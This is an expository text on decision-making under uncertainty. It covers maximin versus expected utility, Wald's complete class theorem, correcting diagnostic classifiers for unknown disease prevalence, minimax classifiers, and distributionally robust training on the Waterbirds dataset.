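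A common way to represent this attitude is to set utility equal to the logarithm of wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For someone with 10,000 dollars, the sure 100 dollars is then worth about 5 cents more than the gamble. If the payoffs were in units of utility instead of dollars, Soares would take the gamble at once, because those numbers would already include the pain of losing.

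With the same utilities, drawer A in the Game of Drawers is as bad for this person as a certain loss of about 770 dollars in either box. An expected utility maximiser therefore avoids it whatever their credences about the boxes, and so does a maximin agent. If the amounts in the game are already utilities, the small chance of a large gain fully makes up for the likely loss, so taking drawer A in Box 1 isn't obviously reckless. The game therefore doesn't prove that maximin agents will ruin themselves, but it does show that the utilities, rather than maximin, protect an agent from ruinous gambles. This removes one of the main reasons for adopting maximin.

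Soares also shows that sensible people can refuse two bets separately but accept them together, even if their credences are precise. One bet costs a million dollars and pays 2,000,001 dollars if a coin lands heads. The other costs and pays the same, but wins if the coin lands tails. He would refuse either bet alone, since losing a million dollars would be a disaster, but would take both for a certain gain of 1 dollar. Risk aversion explains these choices, but it can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's bets.

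He grants that maximin can be a useful rule of thumb for people. The bets they face, from nature or from other people, aren't in units of utility, and most goods are worth less to us the more of them we have. People are overconfident and underestimate how long their plans will take, and those who offer them bets often have ulterior motives. When people imagine the worst case, they usually think of losing the bet rather than of a cosmic disaster, so focusing on the worst case can correct their optimism without paralysing them.

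### The complete class theorem

The coin in the tennis bet illustrates a general result. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), the statistician Abraham Wald compared procedures for choosing on the basis of data by their risk, meaning their expected loss in each possible state. He proved that, under certain conditions, for every procedure there is one that minimises average risk under some prior and has no higher risk in any state.

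Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) gives a short proof for finitely many states, with an example of three acts.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 2 | 2 |
| First gamble | 1 | 10 |
| Second gamble | 10 | 1 |

If the credal set contains every probability and the agent can't toss coins, maximin selects the safe act, even though no single credence makes that act best. If $p$ is the credence in state 1, the gambles are worth $10-9p$ and $1+9p$, and at least one of these is always 5.5 or more, which is better than the safe act. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles also beats the safe act, because it has an expected utility of 5.5 in both states.

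The general proof treats each act as a point, with one coordinate for its utility in each state. The agent can reach every point between the original ones by tossing coins to choose among acts, so the set of achievable points is convex. Suppose the agent's choice is admissible, meaning that no achievable point is at least as good in every state and better in some. Then no achievable point improves on the choice, and a line (or a plane, if there are three states) can separate the achievable points from those that would. The slope of the line gives each state a weight of zero or more. These weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a prior under which the agent's choice has the highest expected utility.

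Wald called his conditions weak, but *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) describes the compactness and continuity that his theorems need as strong assumptions. It notes that, without them, some problems have admissible procedures that are not best under any ordinary prior. With finitely many states and acts, the theorem holds without these complications.

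### The least favourable prior

In the Game of Drawers, the best drawer is worth the larger of $3+2q$ and $2+8q$. This value is smallest at $q=0$, so the least favourable prior is certainty of facing Box 1. The maximin agent chooses as if it held that prior.

A standard example from statistics shows how odd this prior can be. Suppose the factory manager wants to estimate the machine's failure rate $\theta$ from $k$ failures in $n$ runs, and the loss is the square of the error. In *Minimax estimation* (2013), Hoff derives the estimate

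$$\frac{k+\sqrt{n}/2}{n+\sqrt{n}},$$

which is the best one under a Beta$(\sqrt{n}/2,\sqrt{n}/2)$ prior. Its expected loss is the same for every $\theta$. Any other estimate has an average loss under that prior at least as high, so its largest loss must be at least as high too. This makes Hoff's estimate minimax and the prior least favourable.

For 100 runs, the prior is Beta(5,5), as if the manager had already seen five failures and five successes. If two of those runs fail, the estimate is 0.064, while the observed rate is 0.02. If the true rate is 0.02, the minimax estimate's expected squared error is about ten times that of the observed proportion. The minimax estimate has the smaller expected squared error only when the true rate is between about 0.29 and 0.71, where estimation is hardest.

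For 10,000 runs the prior becomes Beta(50,50), which is much more concentrated around one half. But planning more test runs is not evidence that a machine fails about half the time. The least favourable prior depends on the decision problem, while a manager's credences should depend on evidence about the machine. So a minimax choice is Bayesian in the sense that some prior would lead to it, even if nobody would have reason to believe that prior.

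Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that an agent who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as if maximising it. This result applies to complete plans, which the agent chooses before learning anything.

Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, show that whether a maximin investor trades can depend on whether they commit before or after seeing the price. In a simplified version of their example, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and an investor's credal set puts its expected value anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The price is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.2 and is independent of the final value. A maximin investor who sees the price first will not trade, because buying at −0.2 and selling at 0.2 both have a lowest expected gain of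 −0.3. But an investor can also place limit orders in advance, specifying how much to buy or sell at each price. Buying at the low price and selling at the high one gains 0.2 on average whatever the asset turns out to be worth, so a maximin investor chooses this plan.

An expected utility maximiser who thinks the asset is worth about 0 would place the same orders. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version of this for investors who can use limit orders. For a rule based on a credal set, the prior that would lead an expected utility maximiser to the same choices is always in the set or a mixture of its members, so it need not be extreme. The difference between maximin and expected utility reappears when the investor chooses after seeing the price, as it did when the agent learned which urn a marble came from.

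### What the theorem leaves open

Supporters of expected utility often cite the complete class theorem against imprecise credences. In forum debates, defenders of imprecise credences reply that the theorem doesn't determine which prior an agent should use. Demski agrees that it supports only using "some" prior, and that the case for one that spreads credence widely must rest on other considerations. Both gambles in his example are best under some prior, and so is drawer A, which is the best choice for anyone whose credence in Box 2 is below 1/6. Soares's objection to drawer A therefore depends on a judgement about how likely each box is, which the theorem can't provide.

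A reply in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a 2026 forum thread, makes a related point about a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond. The theorem assumes that the agent's rule always names at least one acceptable option, and derives a complete ranking from these choices. If the rule accepts two options, the theorem treats them as equally good. But an agent who couldn't compare them and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent must have a complete ranking in mind while deliberating.

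These replies are right about how an agent should think, but they don't justify everything it might do. The complete class theorem still counts against refusing both of Elga's bets, or taking the safe act when a coin toss is available. An agent can use a credal set to find a plan and then check that the plan is admissible. If it is, the agent will act as if it had a prior, without having had to justify one as a description of its beliefs.

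### Real adversaries and catastrophic outcomes

Maximin is easy to justify when an opponent chooses the state after seeing the agent's choice. If an opponent picks the box, you will get Box 1, and drawer A has the higher expected value. Soares accepts this, but wants the agent to have evidence of an opponent. Suppose your credence that an opponent picks the box is $c$, and otherwise each box is equally likely. Your credence in Box 2 is then $(1-c)/2$, which is below 1/6 only if $c$ is above 2/3. Maximin picks drawer A whatever $c$ is. This can suit an agent who has little time to think and often faces opponents, but it wastes money when the box is chosen at random.

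A different defence appeals to catastrophic outcomes. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses a version of maximin that compares the worst outcomes instead of the lowest expected utilities. Under this version, you would choose drawer B. Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using the rule: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could lead to outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

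The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy, using an example with two options. The first leads either to 100 dollars or to being shot, and the second leads either to 50 dollars or to a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, the second seems clearly better, and an expected utility maximiser will nearly always agree. Suppose 50 dollars has utility 0, 100 dollars has 1, the slap has −1 and being shot has −100,000. The second option is then better whenever the chance of being shot is above about 1 in 50,000, even if the slap is certain. Under Rawls's conditions, maximin is useful because the regulator can often choose without settling the probabilities. But Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, and Sunstein notes that dismissing a threat as unrealistic involves a judgement of probability.

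Sunstein thinks real policies rarely meet the condition about gains, because eliminating the worst case usually costs a lot and may create other dangers. He imagines a new technology that could bring annual net benefits of 2 billion dollars or a net loss of 10 million. Maximin recommends a ban, but Sunstein would consider allowing the technology if the country can easily bear the loss. If those are the only two outcomes and utility is proportional to money, a ban has the higher expected utility only when the probability of the good outcome is below about 0.5%.

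He rejects the common objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because the objection presupposes probabilities that nobody has. He instead considers how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the regulator gives up by avoiding it. Considering what the regulator gives up brings his approach closer to minimax regret, which would also allow the technology, since a ban could mean forgoing 2 billion dollars to avoid a loss of 10 million.

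Sunstein's test matters most when there are many hazards. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to eliminate. It also faces very bad but not catastrophic dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing the catastrophes and have nothing left for the other dangers. Sunstein still favours strong precautions when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise, even if some precautions later prove excessive.

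## A diagnostic classifier used where the prevalence of disease is unknown

Sunstein's regulator has no probabilities for the catastrophes it might prevent. A clinic with a diagnostic model usually knows more, because tests on past patients show how strongly each result indicates the disease. The clinic may lack only the prevalence, which is the base rate of the disease among its own patients.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here "diseased" and "healthy". Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and each probability depends on how common that class was in the training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A classifier trained on the study's data has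 learned from a sample with 50% prevalence, but few clinics have that prevalence among their patients.

### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

Let $D$ stand for diseased, $H$ for healthy and $x$ for a patient's measurements. In odds form, Bayes's rule is

$$\frac{P(D\mid x)}{P(H\mid x)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(x\mid D)}{P(x\mid H)}.$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common these measurements are among diseased people than among healthy ones. Under label shift each class looks the same as before, so this ratio is the same in the new clinic and only the first factor changes. If the model gives a probability $s$ and its training data had prevalence $\pi_0$, the clinic can divide out the old odds and multiply by the new ones. The corrected probability $p$ at prevalence $\pi$ satisfies

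$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For more than two classes, Saerens and colleagues multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence gives a patient a 0.8 probability of disease. The odds are 4 to 1, and because the training odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 4. In a clinic with 5% prevalence, the odds of disease are $4\times 5/95$, or 0.21, and the probability is 0.17.

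Treatment lowers utility by 20 and always works, while untreated disease lowers it by 100, so treating maximises expected utility when the probability of disease is above 0.2. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) uses the general rule that the odds of disease at the threshold equal the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the benefit of treating a diseased one. Here those odds are 20/80. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins above a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%, which implies that the benefit to someone who would otherwise fall ill is about 12 times the harm to someone who wouldn't.

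For this patient, the odds of disease reach 1/4 when the prevalence odds are 1/16. The clinic should therefore treat if the prevalence is above 1/17, or 5.9%.

The correction assumes that the model is calibrated on its training population, meaning that 80% of the people there who score 0.8 have the disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size after the correction. A small error in the score can therefore matter as much as an error in the prevalence. If 85% of those people actually had the disease, the likelihood ratio would be 5.7 and the break-even prevalence would fall from 5.9% to 4.2%.

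### Deciding about one patient

The clinic believes that its prevalence is between 2% and 7%.

| Prevalence | Probability of disease | Expected cost without treatment | Cost of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.075 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 4.5% | 0.159 | 15.9 | 20 |
| 7% | 0.231 | 23.1 | 20 |

If the clinic's credences about the prevalence average 4.5%, the probability of disease is 0.16 and the clinic should not treat. Under maximin expected utility, it should treat, because the highest expected cost is 20 with treatment and 23.1 without. Under minimax regret over the credal set, it should not treat, because treating costs at most 12.5 more than the best choice (at 2% prevalence), while not treating costs at most 3.1 more (at 7%).

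The result here also depends on the benchmark for regret. When regret is measured against the best act in each state, the largest expected regret is 18.49 for treating and 18.51 for not treating, so that version of the rule only barely favours treating.

As with the factory machine, only the mean of the credences matters for a single decision. If $\mu$ is the clinic's distribution over prevalences, with mean $\bar\pi$, and $L$ is the likelihood ratio of the score, then

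$$P(D\mid s)=\frac{\int \pi L\,d\mu}{\int (\pi L+1-\pi)\,d\mu}=\frac{\bar\pi L}{\bar\pi L+1-\bar\pi}.$$

A clinic that is certain the prevalence is 4.5% and a clinic that gives equal credence to 2% and 7% should both arrive at a disease probability of 0.159. If the second clinic corrected the score for each prevalence and took the plain average of the results, it would get 0.153, which is slightly too low. A high score is slightly more likely where the disease is more common, so observing one raises the credence in 7% from 0.50 to 0.53.

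A clinic that sees many patients can also learn its prevalence, even if nobody tells it who was ill.

### Estimating the prevalence from unlabelled patients

Suppose a simple version of the model gives every patient a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and flags those who score 0.8. It flags 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. These rates belong in a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier assigns members of each true class to each predicted class.

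1. Measure the two rates on labelled patients whom the developers kept out of the training data.
2. Run the model on new patients without diagnoses and count the fraction $f$ that it flags.
3. Solve $f=0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)$ for the prevalence, which gives $\pi=(f-0.2)/0.6$.
4. Use this prevalence to correct each patient's probability.

If the model flags 230 of 1,000 patients, the estimated prevalence is 5%. The raw proportion, 23%, would be a very poor estimate because most of the flagged patients are healthy.

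With more classes, the clinic solves one such equation for each class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that the estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, under three conditions. Each class must look the same as before, every class in the new population must have appeared in the training data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. In the example, even a biased or badly calibrated model meets the third condition as long as it flags diseased and healthy patients at different rates. If the rates were equal, step 3 would divide by zero.

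Suppose a pneumonia model is trained on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it starts predicting pneumonia for 5% of patients. The real rate could be higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to underpredict it in doubtful cases.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with the training prevalence as a guess. It then repeatedly corrects every new patient's probability for the current guess and averages the corrected probabilities to get the next guess. For the 1,000 patients above, the first guess is 0.5. The scores then average $0.23\times0.8+0.77\times0.2=0.34$, which becomes the second guess. Correcting the scores for a prevalence of 0.34 lowers their average to 0.24, and later rounds give 0.19 and 0.15. The guesses settle at 0.05, the same answer as before.

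The two methods agree here because the model gives only two scores. With finer scores, EM can use the difference between a patient at 0.6 and one at 0.95, which a count of flagged patients ignores. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes EM as maximum likelihood estimation with the classifier's outputs in place of the true probabilities, so those outputs need to be right. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) notes that EM is guaranteed to approach the true frequencies only if the classifier is calibrated for every class. It also reports that EM consistently beat the confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons when researchers calibrated the classifier first. The paper's own method starts from the cases the classifier is most confident about and updates the class frequencies one case at a time. It needs a weaker form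 of calibration and gave better estimates than EM on two standard image datasets.

Saerens and colleagues tested both older methods on artificial data. They trained a neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up 10% to 90% of the total. They repeated this ten times.

| True frequency of the first class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true frequency |
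|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM recovered most of the lost accuracy even though it overestimated a frequency of 10% by almost half. Most cases in these sets were evidently far enough from the decision boundary that the error did not change their classification. The patient with a score of 0.8 is close to the boundary, so an error of that size could easily change the decision.

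Random variation also makes the clinic's estimate imprecise. With 1,000 patients, an estimate of 5% has a 95% interval from about 1% to 9%, which is wider than the range the clinic started with. With 10,000 patients the interval is 3.6% to 6.4%, which still includes the break-even prevalence, and with 100,000 it is 4.6% to 5.4%. A better model that flagged 95% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones would more than halve the sampling error for the same number of patients.

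### When the classes themselves look different

Both methods attribute every change in the scores to a change in prevalence. Suppose the new clinic has an older scanner, whose images lead the model to flag 25% of healthy patients instead of 20%. If the true prevalence is 5%, the model flags $0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.25=27.8\%$ of patients, and the clinic estimates a prevalence of 12.9%. It then calculates a 0.37 probability of disease for a flagged patient and treats them, although the true probability is 0.14.

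Collecting more scans would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong figure. The clinic can't detect the problem with the two-score model, because some prevalence fits any flagged fraction between 20% and 80% perfectly. Finer scores might show that no mixture of the old classes fits the new data, but they won't always. The model is misspecified because the clinic never considers a change in the scanner.

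The clinic can avoid the assumption by giving a definitive test to a random sample of patients. In this example, 100 such tests estimate the prevalence about as precisely as 1,000 unlabelled scans, and they remain valid however the scanner has changed. They also provide a rough check on how often the model flags healthy patients.

### The minimax classifier

A clinic that has to fix its policy before seeing any patients could apply the worst-case rule to the whole policy instead of to one patient at a time. Saerens and colleagues mention this as a way to avoid estimating the prevalence.

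Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, explain how it works. A fixed policy has an average cost $R_1$ for diseased patients and $R_0$ for healthy ones, so its overall cost is

$$R(\pi)=\pi R_1+(1-\pi)R_0,$$

a straight line in the prevalence. The lowest cost available at each prevalence forms a curve that lies on or below all of these lines. The minimax classifier is the best policy for the prevalence at which this curve is highest, which is the least favourable prior. If the peak is not at either end, the policy's line is flat there, so diseased and healthy patients have the same average cost and a change in prevalence makes no difference.

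With the two-score model, the clinic has three natural policies.

| Policy | Cost per healthy patient | Cost per diseased patient | Average cost at 2% | Average cost at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Treat flagged patients | 4 | 36 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Treat everyone | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If the prevalence could be anything from 0 to 100%, the minimax policy is to treat everyone. This guarantees a cost of 20 but doesn't use the model, and at realistic prevalences it costs several times as much as the alternatives. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give a similar example from marketing, where guarding against the worst case can mean assuming there are no potential customers.

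They propose minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is how far a classifier falls short of the best one for the same prevalence. They prove that only two cases need checking, one where all patients are healthy and one where all are ill. Treating everyone has a largest regret of 20, which occurs when all patients are healthy. Treating only flagged patients has a largest regret of 16 and treating nobody has one of 80, both when all patients are ill. Treating only flagged patients is therefore the best of the three. If the clinic is willing to randomise, it can reduce the largest regret to 10 by also treating three in eight of the unflagged patients. If the classifier gave finer scores, the clinic could get a similar effect by lowering the threshold for treatment.

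Limiting the range of possible prevalences makes both minimax and minimax regret more sensible. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* develops a minimax classifier that lets the user set such limits. If the prevalence is limited to between 2% and 7%, minimax selects treating flagged patients, with a loss of at most 6.2. Minimax regret selects treating nobody, because the loss is then at most 0.8 more than under the best policy, while treating flagged patients can lose 2.6 more. Each rule made the same choice for the single patient.

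*Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* presents a version of the worst-case (minimax) rule that developers can add to an existing neural network, so they don't always have to train a new model. But a minimax rule gives up performance at likely prevalences to protect against unlikely ones, so it is a poor choice for a clinic that can soon estimate its own prevalence. It makes more sense where the prevalence changes faster than anyone can measure it.

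### Scoring a model over a range of prevalences

A hospital may want to compare two models before it knows where it will use them. Flores and colleagues argue that the usual measures, accuracy and AUC-ROC, do this badly. Accuracy, the fraction of correct classifications, describes performance at one prevalence and usually treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every patient's predicted odds of disease would not change it.

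They also prove that, for a calibrated model, AUC-ROC is proportional to an average of accuracy over different prevalences. But the model's scores determine how much weight each prevalence gets. AUC-ROC can therefore weight prevalences differently for two models trained on the same data, and nobody chose either set of weights.

For the alternative measure, experts specify the lowest and highest plausible prevalence and the relative harm of the two errors. The measure then averages the model's net benefit (its correct decisions, weighted by their value) over that range. The average gives equal weight to equal intervals of log odds, because prevalences can differ by factors of ten or more between populations. For a range of 2% to 7%, the mean prevalence under this weighting is 4.0%, compared with a midpoint of 4.5%.

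The average has a simple formula, a version of the log score. The ordinary log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to what happened. The new version first clips the scores, moving any that fall outside a certain band to the nearest edge. The clinic's band runs from 0.77 to 0.92 on the model's original scale. Patients who score below 0.77 go untreated at every prevalence from 2% to 7%, and those above 0.92 are treated at every one, so differences between scores on the same side of the band can't affect a decision. This agrees with a result by Mishra and colleagues that, among versions of a risk model that keep patients in the same order, those calibrated at the treatment threshold have the highest net benefit.

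Flores and colleagues illustrate the measure with predictions of death in intensive care, using the public part of a large American dataset. Both accuracy and AUC-ROC were higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But when they compared the groups at equal death rates, over a range of rates, the model did consistently worse for African American patients. The difference in accuracy came entirely from the different death rates. The model separated survivors from non-survivors better among African American patients, but its probabilities for them were badly calibrated. The sample was too small to support a conclusion about the model, and in the full dataset the model predicted about equally well for both groups. Still, the example shows that accuracy and AUC-ROC can be higher for the group in which a model performs worse at equal death rates.

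The measure adjusts the threshold to each prevalence in the range, which assumes that the clinic will know its prevalence by the time it uses the model. Flores and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. The measure can help a clinic pick a model, but the clinic still has to decide what prevalence to enter when a patient arrives.

### Five datasets under simulated shift

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how much such shifts affect current models. None of their data is medical, but the problem has the same form. In their opening example, a bank's model sorts customer messages and passes a message to a person when it is less than 90% confident. After a service outage, the share of complaints rises from one in ten to four in ten, and the bank needs to know whether 90% confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy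 as before.

They studied Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities over whatever options the user lists. It was not trained on these tasks, so it has no known training class frequencies to correct. They compared it with DeBERTa, a smaller language model that they trained on each task. The five datasets cover customer requests (CLINC150 and HWU64), financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question. For each dataset, they drew 50 sets of class frequencies at random around the original ones and resampled the test cases to match.

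The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classes | Jev's calibration error without shift | Increase under shift, Jev minus DeBERTa | Effect of EM on Jev's error under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 3.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 9.5 | +1.7 | −2.7 |
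| Hate speech | 3 | 27.9 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Question type | 6 | 4.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

After correction for the number of tests, Jev's error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial sentiment, and even that result is fragile. When Iqbal and colleagues averaged over 2,000 sets of frequencies, the difference on financial sentiment fell from 1.7 points to 0.4, and the difference was at most one point on every dataset. They conclude that moderate shifts matter less for these models than their calibration error without any shift.

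EM requires a model's training frequencies. Jev's were unavailable, so its average prediction on unlabelled development data took their place. This significantly reduced Jev's error on financial sentiment and hate speech, where calibration was worst. Starting from the true class frequencies instead increased the error. On financial sentiment, the error under shift was 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 with Jev's average prediction and 17.2 with the true frequencies. Jev assigned only 41% of its probability to neutral news, which made up 59.5% of the cases, and EM treated this existing bias as a change in the class frequencies. A clinic could make the same mistake with a vendor's model by entering an accurate prevalence when the model's scores reflect a different one.

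Recalibrating on labelled data before applying EM helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech, it reduced the error under shift from 27.1 points to 7.1, while EM alone reduced it to 25.4.

The averages also hide large differences between individual shifts. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which a model would answer about 80% of cases itself. On hate speech, the worst single shift raised Jev's error rate on the cases it answered by up to 22 points. An organisation that uses a model in one place faces one particular shift, so it has reason to check the threshold on its own cases even if the average effect is small. The simulation also favours EM. Resampling changes only the class frequencies and not the texts within each class, so the simulation includes nothing like the clinic's older scanner.

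## An image classifier misled by backgrounds: training against the worst distribution in a set

A clinic can correct a diagnostic model after training if only the class frequencies have changed, but this correction won't fix a model that has learned the wrong cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of on the lungs. Such a model can score well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and fail elsewhere. Developers can try to prevent this during training by aiming for good results under every distribution in a set, not only the one that produced the data.

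### The Waterbirds test

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem with a dataset they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a useful but sometimes misleading clue. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the group sizes.

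| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how bad the model's prediction is for one image. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way until it classified every training image correctly. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% when each group was weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. Errors in a small group barely lower the average, so a model that got every waterbird on land wrong could still average 98.8%.

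The gap varies between runs. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) gives a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% for ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The dataset also contains some incorrect labels, as Hill and colleagues point out, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

### Minimising the worst expected loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that solve

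$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of distributions the model might face. If utility is minus the loss, this is maximin expected utility, with $\mathcal{Q}$ as the credal set and the possible models as the acts.

Developers usually draw $\mathcal{Q}$ in one of three ways. A divergence ball contains every distribution within some radius of the training data, using a measure such as relative entropy,

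$$R(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{p_0(s)}.$$

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) explains that such a ball around the observed data can only change the weights of images already collected. A Wasserstein ball limits how far the images would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it also includes altered images that nobody has collected. Group DRO allows any mixture of known groups, such as the four in Waterbirds, but assumes that the distribution of images within each group stays the same, as label shift does for classes.

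Sagawa and colleagues prefer groups because training against the worst distribution in a large ball can prepare a model for implausible distributions. For example, a distribution made up only of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land has a relative entropy of $\ln(4795/56)$, or 4.45, from the training data. A ball wide enough to include it also includes a distribution made up of any other 56 training images, such as the 56 with the worst labelling errors.

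The expected loss under a mixture is an average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group. The training algorithm approaches that worst case gradually:

1. Give every group an equal weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a training image from it and calculate the loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so they add up to 1.
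4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Return to step 2.

With four groups and $\eta=0.1$, a loss of 2 on an image of a waterbird on land raises that group's weight from 0.25 to 0.29. Groups with high losses therefore have a growing effect on the network's training until their losses fall.

### Robust training compared with reweighting

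At first this barely helped on two of Sagawa and colleagues' three datasets. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so every group's training loss is close to zero and the algorithm has no worst group to improve, even though the network still does poorly on new images from some groups. The method worked much better once they stopped the network from fitting the training data so closely, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. Small groups lose more accuracy between training and test, so adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ a constant, raised the figure for group DRO to 90.5%.

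A simpler remedy is to draw each group equally often and minimise the average loss as usual. The comparison below gives worst-group accuracy after tuning. The CelebA task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. The MultiNLI task is to identify how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal group sampling | Group DRO |
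|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

If the loss were a convex function of the parameters (and a few technical conditions held), some set of weights, the least favourable prior, would reproduce the robust model exactly. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, and Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which every reweighting produces a model with a worst-case loss of 1, although another model achieves 0.6. Maximin selects that other model even though it isn't best under any single prior, as with the safe act in the discussion of the complete class theorem.

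Later work has weakened the case for group DRO over good reweighting. Hill and colleagues studied a method that trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on held-out images. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 and found that retraining generally helped only if the held-out images were better balanced than the original training images. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that learns a weight for each training image. It outperformed group DRO while using fewer group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents another method that weights individual images. It matched or beat several methods that need a group label for every training image.

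However, equal weights are not always best. Hill and colleagues report that the best balance on MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) therefore uses how easily the network's features separate the groups to estimate which way to shift the proportions.

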